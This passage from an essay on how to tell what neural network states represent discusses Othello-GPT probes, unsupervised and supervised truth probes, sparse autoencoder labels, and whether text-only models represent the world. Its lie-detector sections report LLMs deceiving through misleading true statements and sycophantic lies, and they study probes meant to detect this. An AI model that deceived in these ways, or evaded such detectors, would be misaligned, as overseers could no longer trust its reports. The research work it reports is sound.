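The poodle tells her nothing, and neither would a thousand more poodles. A few hairless dogs would be more use. The same idea gives a general procedure for the specific question:

1. List the contents that fit the evidence so far, including the dull ones.
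2. Find or make inputs on which those contents predict different activity.
3. Record what the state does on those inputs.
4. Intervene on the state, and compare the effect with what each content predicts.
5. Report which rivals survive, and which ones nobody tested.

To intervene, she could switch the unit on while the network processes a picture of a chair. If later layers use the unit as a sign of dogs, the network's dog categories should become more likely. If they use it as a sign of fluffy animals, "rabbit" and "alpaca" should become more likely too.

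One picture rarely settles whether a unit represents dogs or furry texture, because a unit that represents dogs can still respond to a furry cushion by mistake. How much that response counts as evidence depends on what fixes the unit's content. Suppose a researcher thinks training does. If the training pictures included plenty of hairless dogs and furry cushions, the algorithm kept pushing the unit away from following texture, and an occasional response to a cushion looks like an error. If they included none, training didn't favor following dogs over following texture. Testing the unit on such pictures afterward will show which property it follows, but can't show that it was supposed to follow the other one.

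### Colour or ownership on the Othello board

Across two early studies of Othello-GPT, a network trained on lists of Othello moves, researchers changed their answer to the specific question but kept their answer to the general one. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) used probes that classified each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes did badly, getting 20.4% of squares wrong at best, compared with about 27% on an untrained network with random weights. Probes with two layers, which can combine values in more complicated ways, got only 1.7% wrong. On the untrained network these probes still got about a quarter of the squares wrong, so they weren't simply computing the board themselves. The team concluded that the network represents the board in an essentially nonlinear form.

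A year later, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, kept the network and changed the categories. Their linear probes sorted squares into *mine*, *yours* and *empty*, where "mine" means belonging to the current player. They compared the accuracy of these probes with that of the older kinds:

| Probe | Categories | Best accuracy in any layer |
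|---|---|---|
| linear | black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| two-layer | black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| linear | mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

Colour and ownership are easy to confuse because they coincide on every other move. Let c be 1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, and let t be 1 on Black's turns and −1 on White's. Ownership is m = c × t, with 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours". Since m equals c on Black's turns and −c on White's, a researcher who looked only at Black's turns could not tell the two contents apart.

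This also explains why the linear colour probes failed. If the network stores m along a direction, a probe has to multiply m by t to recover the colour, and a linear probe can only add. Such a probe could distinguish empty squares from occupied ones, but it would do no better than chance on the colour of each disc. About 53% of the squares in the 2022 data were empty, so it should be right about 53 + 47/2, or roughly 76%, of the time, which is close to the 75% in the table. The two-layer probes succeeded because they could do the multiplication.

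The network's activity carries information about both colour and ownership, but a later layer can read ownership more easily. The task also requires ownership, because a move in Othello is legal if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, whichever colour the player has.

Both teams also edited the network's activity. After each edit, they took as many of the network's top predictions as there were legal moves on the altered board, and counted illegal moves included and legal moves missed as errors. Without an edit, the predictions averaged 2.68 errors against the altered board. Li and colleagues reduced this to 0.12 by adjusting the activations step by step until their probe gave the new board. On boards that no legal game could produce, errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. Nanda and colleagues only had to add a multiple of the "mine" or "yours"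 vector, which left 0.10 errors. Adding the "empty" vector to erase a disc left 0.02.

At any one position, turning a black disc white is the same edit as turning one of *mine* into one of *yours*, or the reverse, so a successful edit is equally good evidence that the model represents black and white or mine and yours. Better evidence for mine and yours is that the same "mine" vector worked across a thousand partial games, which presumably included turns for both players. A fixed "black" vector would have pushed discs the wrong way on half of them. Nanda and colleagues also found that some attention heads, which pass information from earlier moves to later ones, drew only on the current player's moves, and others only on the opponent's.

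The claim that the network represents the board therefore still held, but with the categories *mine* and *yours* in place of *black* and *white*. The claim that the representation was essentially nonlinear had depended on using *black* and *white*, so it failed.

Later work has supported the general claim more than the specific one. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game and report up to 99% accuracy in recovering the board layout without supervision. Testing more models makes it less likely that the first result was a fluke, but it helps to choose between two contents only if the tests include cases where those contents differ.

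The internal board also doesn't fully explain Othello-GPT's predictions. From about the middle of a game, the network often computed the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where probes could read the whole board. Nanda and colleagues suggest that it may use shortcuts when few squares are left. Editing the internal board still changed its predictions in these late positions, so the network seems to use both the board and the shortcuts.

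Their paper warns against "projecting our preconceptions" onto a network, and gives an example in which simplicity alone doesn't settle what a unit represents. Suppose a network that computes gravity has a unit whose value is the square of the distance between two objects. One could call this a nonlinear representation of distance. But gravity depends on the square of distance, so one could equally call it a linear representation of the quantity the calculation requires.

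### Looking for truth without labels

Nobody disputes where the discs are on an Othello board. It is much harder to find out whether a state in a language model represents truth, because truth often coincides with what people usually say, what the model is about to say, and what the user wants to hear.

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to find truth without telling the probe which statements were true. They worried that models trained on human text would repeat human mistakes, and that people could not always supply the right labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search, starts with yes-or-no questions such as "Are cats mammals?". They write each question twice, once answered "Yes" and once answered "No", and record the model's activations for both. They then subtract the average "Yes" activation from the "Yes"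 activations and the average "No" activation from the "No" ones, because otherwise the probe could just detect the last word.

The probe then gives each version a probability of being true, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No". Training minimises this quantity, averaged over all the questions:

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The left-hand term penalises inconsistency, since the probabilities of a statement and its negation should add up to 1. The right-hand term penalises hedging, because without it the probe could output 0.5 for everything and be perfectly consistent. If p⁺ is 0.9 and p⁻ is 0.2, the penalty is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. If both are 0.5, the penalty is 0 + 0.25 = 0.25.

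Across five models, the method answered 71.2% of questions correctly, against 67.2% for the models' own answers after a correction for bias towards one answer. A probe trained with the right labels reached 83.7%. (Nothing in the method determines which of the two groups of answers is the true one, so the researchers used whichever assignment scored better.)

They also ran a test that separates *true* from *what the model will say*. They put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt to make the model more likely to answer wrongly. This had little effect on most models, but it lowered UnifiedQA's accuracy from 80.4% to 70.9%. The probe's accuracy on UnifiedQA rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. So for that model, at least, the probe wasn't just detecting the answer the model was about to give.

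Negated sentences test a different rival, that a probe has found familiar combinations of words rather than truth. Such a probe would tend to classify both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" as true, because "Paris" and "France" belong together in both. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, examined the method of Burns and colleagues and one by Azaria and Mitchell that uses labels, and found that both "fail to generalize in very basic ways". Some truth probes in the study did worse than chance on negated statements.

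Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, showed that the problem lies partly in the training rule. Let h assign 1 or 0 to each question in any way, for instance according to whether it has an even number of letters, and set p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. The two probabilities add up to 1, so the consistency penalty is zero. One of them is always 0, so the hedging penalty is also zero. For 20 questions there are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, ways to assign the values, and all of them get a perfect score even though only one is the list of correct answers.

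Whether a linear probe would learn a silly assignment depends on which patterns stand out in the activations, so the proof alone doesn't show that it would. The team made a pattern stand out by adding either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt asking a language model, Chinchilla, whether a film review was positive. The probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to chance (50%). A substantial number of them sorted the prompts by the added word with 100% accuracy, although the probes differed only in their random starting values.

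In a more realistic version, the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, again chosen at random, and the probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. In another version, Alice disliked capitalism, so she answered example questions correctly except when the text was about a company. She gave no answer to the final question, but almost half the probes matched the wrong answer she would have given about companies, while doing well on other topics.

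Burns and colleagues had hoped that few features of a model's activity would have the logical structure of truth. But a character's beliefs can be just as consistent as the facts, and keeping track of what different people believe can help a model predict text from the internet. Stricter consistency requirements wouldn't obviously help, because a feature that represents *Alice thinks so* would pass them too.

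### Lie detectors in 2025 and 2026

Many newer probes learn from labelled examples, which rules out "Banana" and "Shed". But a probe can learn anything that correlates with the label "true" in its training data, so using labels introduces new rival contents.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested eight earlier probes against several of these rivals. They asked three language models factual questions, once as a helpful assistant and once in the role of a character who rejects the facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. This gave 8,916 answers. They then measured how often a probe ranked a true answer above a false one, using a score called AUROC, on which 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance and 0 means that the ranking is exactly backwards.

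Most of the probes scored between 0.86 and 0.94. But every true answer followed the assistant's prompt and every false one followed a character's prompt, so a probe could succeed by recognising the prompt. To remove that clue, the researchers placed both answers after the character's prompt. They also built three tests that set truth against a particular rival:

- *Likelihood*: earlier examples in the prompt reward wrong answers, so the false answer becomes the more probable one.
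- *Persona belief*: the model plays someone who privately holds a false belief.
- *Compliance*: the true answer breaks an instruction and the false one obeys it. Asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets, the model gives either "(13)" or "[11]".

The table gives results for Llama 3.3 70B, with each probe described by its training data.

| Training data | Different prompts | Same prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
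|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| true and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| honest and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| facts after an instruction to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| the researchers' new probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

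The older probes do badly in the last column. A score of 0.032 means that the probe nearly always ranked the obedient falsehood above the disobedient truth. Yet that probe's direction can't represent only obedience. After a flat-earther's prompt, the false answer fits the assigned role, but the same probe still ranked the true answer higher about 90% of the time. Perhaps it responds to a mixture of truth and compliance, or to explicit formatting rules in particular. A report on the probe should say that neither "truth" nor "obedience" alone describes what its direction represents.

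The researchers trained the new probe on plain facts and on questions that the model was instructed to answer wrongly, so truth and obedience conflicted in the training data. They acknowledge that its perfect scores on the three tests are therefore unsurprising. Its score of 0.976 on characters absent from the training data is better evidence.

Other recent results suggest that "truth" may be too broad a label. Probes in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) transferred well among five kinds of truth but failed to detect sycophantic lies, in which a model agrees with a user to please them. Transfer between sycophancy and the other kinds was much better in base models, which haven't yet been trained to be chatbots, so a label may fit a direction less well after that training.

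According to *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), truth probes generalise much less well to statements that take a few steps to check. We would expect this if the probes detect *a fact the model can recall*, but also if they detect truth and the model hasn't worked out whether the statement is true.

Even a perfect truth probe might not detect deception. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, found that some models reliably deceive by saying misleading things that aren't false. A seller who is asked whether a car has ever been in an accident could do the same by truthfully replying that it passed its inspection last week. So *false* and *deceptive* are rival contents, and a test that uses only outright lies, which are both, can't tell them apart.

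### Labels for sparse features

The researchers studying truth started with a content and looked for a direction that carried it. A *sparse autoencoder* instead produces thousands of directions first, and someone then has to label them.

Single units often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers look for directions that are easier to interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild another network's activation vector a from a long list of directions d₁, d₂, …, using only a few at a time:

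a ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Here b is a constant vector, and each fᵢ is zero or positive. Training penalises both the difference between a and its reconstruction and the total size of the f's. The second penalty keeps most of the f's at zero. A layer with 4,000 units might yield 60,000 directions, which researchers call features. A feature is active when its f is above zero, and perhaps 50 features are active on a given word.

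Nobody can read through 60,000 features by hand, so a common method is to collect the passages on which a feature is most active and ask a language model what they have in common. To score the resulting label, researchers give it to a model along with new passages, and the model predicts where the feature will be active. The more closely the predictions match the feature's real activity, the higher the score.

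The score depends heavily on which passages the researchers choose. In an invented case with 100,000 passages, the 20 on which a feature is most active all name French cities, so the labelling model proposes "French cities". In the whole collection, 200 passages name a French city, and the feature is active on 190 of them. But it is also active on 310 other passages, about French cheese, French elections and so on, so the label is too narrow. A test that drew its positive cases from the strongest activations would not reveal this.

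Labels can be too wide as well. Suppose another feature is active on exactly the 200 passages that name a French city, and the labelling model calls it "European cities". This label fits 2,000 passages, and the feature is inactive on 1,800 of them. But if researchers test the label on 100 random passages where the feature is inactive, only about two should name a European city, so the label would look about 98% accurate on that sample. To catch the mistake, they need to include near misses, such as passages about Milan and Madrid.

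A defender of the narrow label could say that the feature's activity on the 310 extra passages is noise, or an error by a feature that really represents cities. That is sometimes reasonable, especially if the activity is weak. But we can check how the feature affects the model's output by turning it up. If the model then mentions brie and the National Assembly as readily as Lyon, later layers aren't using the feature as a sign of cities.

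Changing a feature's activation can also reveal a content that is not apparent from the passages where the feature is active. A feature might be active just before the name of a French city, on phrases such as "we took the train to". Someone who looked only at those phrases would label it "travel", but if they increased its activation and watched the model's next word, they would label it "about to name a French city".

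### What a model is about to say

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026), published by researchers at Anthropic in July, presents a method that labels a model's activations entirely by their effects. The method is called the Jacobian lens, after the Jacobian, a table of how much each output of a function changes when each input changes slightly. As MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026) explains, the lens measures an activation's effect on the model's later outputs, averaged over many contexts, and labels the activation with whatever it is "poised to verbalize".

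The patterns found in this way form what Gurnee and colleagues call the J-space. They compare it to a global workspace, a proposed part of the mind's architecture whose contents are available for report, deliberate reasoning and flexible use, while most other processing is not. Dehaene and Naccache's (2026) commentary on the work, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, places the J-space in a band of intermediate layers.

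The comparison is mainly relevant to the general question. A state that a system can report, reason with and put to new uses does more than a mere detector, such as the float in a cistern, so it meets Ramsey's challenge better.

The lens contributes less to the specific question than its labels suggest. Averaging over contexts helps by filtering out effects that depend on one prompt. But suppose the lens labels an activation "spider". The model may be representing spiders, the word "spider", or a character's belief that there is a spider in the room, since each could make the model likely to say "spider" later. Taking the label from what the model would say assumes a content-fixing rule, and a researcher would still need cases in which the model says the word without representing the animal, or vice versa.

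### How a wrong label survives

A label can fit the results very well if researchers test it only on the kind of case that suggested it. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) describes a probe for a model's hidden belief. The probe scored 0.985 on questions with two possible answers. When a model lies about such a question, the truth is the answer it didn't give, so a probe can find the "belief" by reading the output and reversing it. The researchers switched to questions with more than two answers, where knowing the lie no longer reveals the truth, and they fitted the probe on honest answers and tested it on concealed ones. Its score fell to chance. A different way of reading the activations, the item-contrast readout, passed the same test.

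Researchers can also make the opposite mistake, concluding from a probe's failure that the model has lost track of the truth. If the model is always instructed to give the true answer, *true* and *the answer it was told to give* are the same in all of the probe's training examples, so no amount of such data will separate them. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) points out that a probe fitted this way can fail in new conditions even though a linear probe could still recover the truth from the model's activity. The failure is therefore evidence against calling it a truth probe, but not evidence that the model lacks a representation of truth.

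A rival that nobody listed is harder to guard against. Farquhar and colleagues mention one in a footnote to their experiment. The prompt gave Alice's opinion as "positive" or "negative", and the answer at the end used the same two words. The probes may have detected Alice's opinion, or only whether the answer repeated the word used for it. A prompt saying that Alice "loved it" would help to separate these possibilities, because the answer "positive" would then agree with her opinion without repeating the word.

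Von Klinski and colleagues had the same difficulty with the probe that uses the question "Did you lie?". On another of their models, Gemma 4, it scored almost perfectly when tested against likelihood, persona belief and compliance. When both answers followed a character's prompt, it scored 0.171. Something other than those three rivals lowered its score, and the researchers conclude that more confounders probably remain.

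They also didn't test whether the direction their own probe uses represents what is true or what the assistant believes. They define a lie as a statement that contradicts what the model says in its normal role as an assistant, and they discarded every question the assistant got wrong. In the questions they kept, the assistant therefore always believes the true answer. This may not matter for a lie detector, which is meant to find out what the model knows and isn't saying. But anyone claiming that the direction represents truth would have to bring back the discarded questions and check whether the probe tracks the truth or the assistant's belief when the assistant is sincerely mistaken.

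## Whether text-only language models represent words or the world

Suppose a researcher finds a direction in a language model's activity along which city names fall in order of latitude, and labels it "latitude". The model has learned only from text, so the direction might represent how people write about cities rather than where they are. The same doubt applies to labels such as "colour", "date" and "capital city", because when people write about a pattern in the world, their writing is likely to contain a matching pattern.

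Someone can accept that text-only language models represent something without taking a position on what they represent. Yetman, for example, rejects the view that the models are look-up tables but deliberately stays neutral on whether they represent features of text or of the wider world.

### The octopus on the cable

The sceptics' best-known argument comes from a 2020 paper by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller. In Williams's retelling, two English speakers, A and B, are stuck on separate desert islands and talk by telegraph over an underwater cable. A super-intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it is very good at statistics and gradually learns which signals tend to follow which. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place. When A sends a message about coconuts, the octopus replies much as B would have, but it has no experience of coconuts and no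 way to connect the signal with them.

Bender and Koller define form as any observable realisation of language, such as marks or bytes. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) summarises their view of meaning as a relation between form and something outside language, especially what a speaker intends to communicate. The octopus has only form, and so does a model that learns from text. Bender and Koller asked whether such a system could understand language. Williams uses the octopus to ask the narrower question of whether any state inside it could represent coconuts.

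Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, trace this worry to the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who in 1990 imagined someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, where every entry leads only to more Chinese. A word might instead be linked to a stored image, to other words, to what two speakers have already agreed on, or to an encyclopedia, but in each case we can still ask what makes that item about anything. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that only *referential grounding*, a connection between a representation and the thing it represents, would solve the problem. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, agrees but holds that the problem remains unsolved.

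The octopus thought experiment is most persuasive if a system can represent coconuts only through causal or informational contact with them. Some researchers have replied that a structural correspondence, like the one between a map and a town, could be enough without such contact.

### Colours, places and dates

Williams describes several correspondences of this kind. In 2021, Abdou and colleagues gave colour words to three language models, BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA. They compared the models' patterns of activity with CIELAB, a system that places colours in a three-dimensional space according to how people perceive them. Words for similar colours tended to produce similar activity. The match was modest but statistically significant with both methods they used.

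Gurnee and Tegmark looked for representations of places and dates in the language models Llama 2 and Pythia. Using linear probes, they could predict the location of a landmark or the date of an event from the activity in certain layers. Values along some dimensions of that activity followed the order of events, so a prompt about one event gave a value between those for earlier and later events. In an earlier study that Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss, Liétard and colleagues tested whether several models encoded the coordinates of cities and which countries share a border. All the models did better than chance, and larger models did better than smaller ones.

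If the octopus resembles these models, it may have a rough colour chart and a rough map. But structural correspondences are very easy to find, so we still need to know whether the chart represents colours. Williams gives two other explanations for the match. One is coincidence, which is hard to rule out for a single finding but is unlikely to explain matches for colours, places and dates in several models.

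His other explanation is harder to dismiss. People may write "red" near "orange" more often than near "green", so the statistics of colour words may have roughly the structure of colour space. The activations of a model that had learned only those statistics would then have a similar structure. If one mapping from activations to word statistics preserves relations, and another from word statistics to colours does too, then applying them in turn gives a relation-preserving mapping from activations to colours. The match with colours is real in that case, but the model may be relying only on the match with word statistics.

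A correspondence gives a state its content only if the system uses that correspondence. Williams divides this requirement into two tests, causal sensitivity and success relevance.

### Adding a vector to a country

Causal sensitivity requires the model's later processing to respond to the relations between points on its internal map. If changing one activation changes the output, that shows the activation matters, but not that its distance or direction from other activations does.

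Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, found evidence of this sort in models ranging from 124 million to 176 billion parameters. They gave a model one solved example, that the capital of France is Paris, and asked for the capital of Poland. In certain layers, the model added a particular vector to its activity, which changed the word it would have output at that point from "Poland" to "Warsaw".

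In a toy example with two dimensions, suppose the point for France is (2, 1) and the point for Paris is (2, 4). The step from France to Paris is (0, 3). If Poland is at (5, 1), the same step leads to (5, 4), which should be close to Warsaw.

The team then extracted the vector from the Polish question and added it while the model was processing other countries. At a layer where the model's output would have been "China", the addition could change it to "Beijing", and "Somalia" could become "Mogadishu". But Williams reports that the addition had no effect in 37% of cases. Often it moved the right capital up the model's list of likely words without putting it at the top. It failed less often on other tasks, such as turning verbs into the past tense.

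One vector that works for many countries is good evidence that the model uses the same simple step for all of them, but weaker evidence that it compares points on its internal map. To support the second claim, Williams has to assume that the model works out the step from France to Paris and then applies it to Poland, which he says goes beyond what the experiment showed. He also thinks that researchers must test each kind of relation separately. A model that responds to the step between two points may not respond to how far apart two colours are, or to whether one region of its activity lies inside another.

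We also can't tell from the experiment whether the vector maps a country to its capital, or the country's name to the word that usually fills the gap.

### If the capital moved to Kraków

Success relevance requires that the correspondence explain why the system does well. Williams imagines that the distances between states of a frog's brain happen to match the distances between asteroids in a distant galaxy. The brain may even respond to the distances between its states. But the asteroids have nothing to do with how the frog catches flies, so its brain states don't represent them.

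To apply this test to a language model, we need to know what counts as success. We can describe what a text-only model does as answering questions, in which case its success depends on the facts, or as predicting the next token (a word or part of a word), in which case its success depends on what people write.

A correct answer is usually also an accurate prediction of what people write, but Williams describes a hypothetical case where the two differ. Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, and for a short while most people haven't heard and go on writing that the capital is Warsaw. A model that hasn't been retrained still outputs "Warsaw" when a user asks for the capital of Poland. This answer is now wrong, though it predicts what people write as accurately as before.

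Nothing inside the model has changed since the day before the move, so we can't tell whether it has failed by examining its activity. We need some other way to determine what its task is.

### What the training rewarded

Williams identifies the model's task from its history, using Shea's idea that a behaviour's function is to produce whatever outcome helped to stabilise it. For a language model, that history is its training.

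In *pre-training*, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next in a text, and training then adjusts the model based on the token that actually does. The usual penalty is log-loss, which is high for confident mistakes. Suppose developers had continued pre-training on texts written just after the move, and 98% of the relevant sentences had "Warsaw" while 2% had "Kraków". A model that gave "Warsaw" a probability of 0.98 and "Kraków" 0.02 would have an average penalty of about 0.1, using natural logarithms. A model that had learned the truth and reversed those probabilities would average about 3.8, so training would push it back towards the outdated answer.

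Likely sentences about capitals are usually true, so pre-training tends to produce true answers. But it rewards those answers for being likely, and it has no way to detect when a likely sentence is false.

Many chatbots then go through *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. People compare pairs of answers and say which they prefer. A separate network, called a reward model, learns to predict their preferences, and its scores guide further training of the language model. If the raters prefer true answers because they are true, the facts help explain why the model answers as it does. Williams concludes that models trained this way can have tasks that involve getting things right. On his view, such a model would fail at its task if it said "Warsaw" after the move, while a model with only pre-training would succeed.

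This still doesn't settle what the internal states represent. A model whose only task is to predict text might use facts about the world to do it. Suppose it has to continue an essay about Poland by someone who is bad at geography. It could start from the real capital and then adjust its answer to fit the writer's likely mistake. Success would still mean predicting the right words, but one of the states it used would represent a fact about Poland. A model might instead go straight from the word "Poland" to the word "Warsaw" without any such state. Since most writing about capitals is accurate, a model whose task is to give true answers could do the same.

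### Separating places from words by experiment

Williams proposes an experiment to find out which correspondence a model uses. Researchers would rearrange its internal states in two ways, once to match the real relations between countries and capitals more closely, and once to match the statistics of the words, then see which change helps the model more. The experiment requires cases where the two arrangements differ. Williams suggests Australia and Nigeria, which people probably mention more often with Sydney and Lagos than with their capitals, Canberra and Abuja.

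Researchers would also have to choose a measure of success that suits the model's training. They should test whether the change makes predictions fit human text better if the model has only been pre-trained, or whether it makes more answers true if the model has also been trained with human feedback.

Chen and colleagues carried out part of such an experiment in 2023 on two models, DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo. They trained probes to read latitude and longitude from the activity caused by a city's name. If the prompt mentioned Tokyo, they could push the activity towards or away from the pattern that the probe associated with Tokyo's real coordinates. Pushing it away made the models much worse at naming the country a city is in. Pushing it towards the right pattern produced a small but statistically significant improvement. The team suggested that the improvement was small because the models were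 already close to the best they could do.

Williams has two reservations. Both models had only pre-training, so he thinks the researchers should have scored their answers by probability rather than truth. This may not matter much in practice, since people rarely write falsehoods such as "Tokyo is in Peru." His more serious objection is that the researchers changed how well the models' activity matched a map, but made no comparable change to how well it matched the statistics of the words. Without that comparison, we can't tell which match the models were using.

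Even the full experiment would depend on which word statistics the researchers chose. "Sydney" may be the city name that appears most often near "Australia", but "Canberra" usually follows the phrase "the capital of Australia is". A model that relied on what follows that phrase would behave the same as one that relied on the real capital. The more detailed the statistics, the more closely they match the facts, until they differ only where most writers are mistaken or out of date. Capital cities provide few of these cases, so a subject on which most people write something false would make a better test.

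Williams assumes, without arguing for it, that structural correspondences can help to fix content. On that assumption, he concludes that a model that processes only text could still represent the world, though he allows that other theories may give a different answer. Experiments have yet to establish whether any model does represent the world and, if so, which parts of it.

### Selected for carrying information

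Coelho Mollo and Millière go further, arguing that some language models already represent things outside language. In the published version of their paper, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), they set two conditions from teleological theories of content. A state must carry information about something in the world, and a process such as training must have selected the state for carrying that information.

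Coelho Mollo and Millière think that text can satisfy the information condition indirectly. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can think about it because they learned of it from others, whose knowledge goes back eventually to somebody who handled it. Coelho Mollo and Millière see a language model as one more link in such a chain. Williams, in a footnote, is less sure that the correlation is good enough, since people constantly write about things that are absent, imaginary or long gone. The word "coconut" is poor evidence of a coconut nearby. That is a problem if the model has to track coconuts as they come and go, but less of one if it only has to pick up general facts about them, such as that they grow on palms.

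For the selection condition, Coelho Mollo and Millière rely mainly on fine-tuning, the further training that turns a pre-trained model into a chatbot. They argue that when raters reward accurate answers, training keeps the internal states that help produce those answers, and keeps them because they carry information about the world. If the chatbot later says something false, it has failed at one of the things it was trained to do, and so it has misrepresented.

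But raters can reward only what they *believe* is accurate. If a rater hasn't heard about Kraków, she will prefer the answer "Warsaw". SmartCredit's human assessors raised the same difficulty. With chatbots, the consistent bias to worry about is a preference for answers that flatter the user, because training would then reward flattery. Goldstein and Levinstein think that language models do represent the world, but they grant an initial reason for scepticism, which is that training pushes the models towards plausible or pleasant text and not directly towards truth.

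Another question is which states the feedback selected. The latitude direction presumably formed during pre-training. It meets the condition if it survived fine-tuning because it helped the model give answers that raters liked, but not if it survived only because fine-tuning left that part of the model unchanged. Researchers could investigate this by disabling the direction in the pre-trained model before fine-tuning and checking whether its answers then earned lower scores from the reward model.

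In a blog post about the published paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more tentatively that pre-training can sometimes be enough on its own. Their best examples are board games such as Othello, where a model can predict the next move by keeping track of the board. The rules determine which moves are legal in each position, so an internal state that tracks the board will nearly always help with prediction, whereas what people write about Poland is less closely tied to the facts.

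### Answer keys, images and robots

Developers now also train language models on problems whose answers a computer program can check. This removes the rater, but success doesn't always depend on the world. When the task is to write code, the checking program can run the code to test whether it works. Success then depends on what the code does, so there is a good case that the model's task concerns the behaviour of programs. But for a question about the capital of Poland, somebody has to write an answer key. If the key still lists Warsaw after the capital moves, training will reward "Warsaw". The model's task could therefore be to agree with the key rather than to be correct, just as it could be to agree with the raters.

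Coelho Mollo and Millière deny that a model needs eyes, or at least images, to represent the world. In their thought experiment, millions of people have an implant, the *sensorigraph*, that records everything they see, hear and do from birth. Developers use the recordings to train a network that predicts the next few seconds of experience from what came before. The network would have far more information about the world than a language model has. But it too would only be predicting the next item in a sequence that people had produced, so the extra senses wouldn't by themselves give it a task that involved the world. A model trained on photographs might likewise represent only patterns of pixels.

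Putting a language model in a robot doesn't help either if a separate controller moves the robot and the language model learns nothing from the result. Coelho Mollo and Millière find newer robot models more interesting, such as Google's Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π-series, which learn from images, language, the robot's sense of its own position and records of its movements in one system. They argue that at least some of these models' internal states are there because they help the robot choose actions that have the right effect on the world.

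How far this holds depends on what the training rewards. If a robot is rewarded for picking up a cup, the cup is part of its task, but if it is rewarded only for copying a human operator's recorded movements, its task is to predict those movements, much as a language model predicts words. A state that represents the cup may be very useful for that prediction, but the claim that the robot has such a state would need the same sort of evidence as the claim about the latitude direction.

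Tools also complicate the matter, because a chatbot that can search the web might read about the move to Kraków and answer correctly without any change to its weights. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask what has the content in such a system. It could be the underlying model, the temporary state of the whole system, or a loop of searches and replies that lasts several minutes.

### What the word "Warsaw" refers to

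Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, turn from the model's internal states to the words it produces. They compare two ways someone might come across the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". Ants might happen to trace it in the sand at a picnic, or it might arrive in a text message from Luke, who is taking a logic class and has just read it in a very short article. The ants have not said anything about anyone, but Luke has said something false about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, since Kurt Gödel proved the result.

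Luke has never met Peano, and his one substantial belief about him is true of Gödel instead. Yet his word "Peano" refers to Peano. Mandelkern and Linzen explain this, as Kripke did, by the history of the word. Luke belongs to a community whose use of "Peano" goes back to Peano, and the ants don't. A language model's training text has the same history. The octopus argument assumes that the model receives bare form, but on this view it receives words that already refer, whether or not the model can tell what they refer to. (Bender and Koller were asking whether a model could *learn* how words relate to the world, which is a different matter from whether its words do.)

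What matters then is whether the model belongs to the community. Mandelkern and Linzen think its fluent conversation is evidence that it does, but they don't claim to have settled the matter. One objection is that a speaker has to intend to use the word as others do. They accept that this may be true, provided the intention can be as simple and unreflective as a young child's, and they leave open whether a language model could have such an intention.

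*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) makes this objection. Many expressions can mean different things on different occasions. For example, "bank" can mean a lender or the side of a river. The paper argues that we need the speaker's intentions to decide between such meanings, and that language models have no intentions of the required kind. It adds that externalism doesn't make intentions unnecessary. Luke knows almost nothing about Peano, but he can still intend to refer to him.

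Mandelkern and Linzen end with an imagined man, Izzy, who has spent his whole life in a sensory deprivation chamber. His only contact is through a screen that shows text and sends messages in response to his brainwaves. In time he learns to write "Get me out of here!" Most people would accept that Izzy can refer to things outside the chamber, even though he has only ever dealt with text. But Izzy is a human who presumably wants to get out, so a sceptic can accept that he refers and attribute this to his intentions. Lederman and Mahowald, whom Mandelkern and Linzen mention, argue instead that language models don't belong to our speech community, but that their words refer anyway because the models are sensitive to whether their training text is intelligible.

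A machine can produce a word that refers to something none of its states represent. When a printer prints an atlas, the word "Warsaw" on the page refers to the city, though no part of the printer represents the city. So if Mandelkern and Linzen are right, a chatbot that says "Warsaw is the capital of Poland" after Poland has moved its capital has produced a false sentence about Poland, even if its only task is to predict text and the prediction is excellent. But the history of the word "latitude" doesn't show that the researcher's direction represents latitude, so she still has to find out what the model uses the direction for.

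## How much else a system must represent

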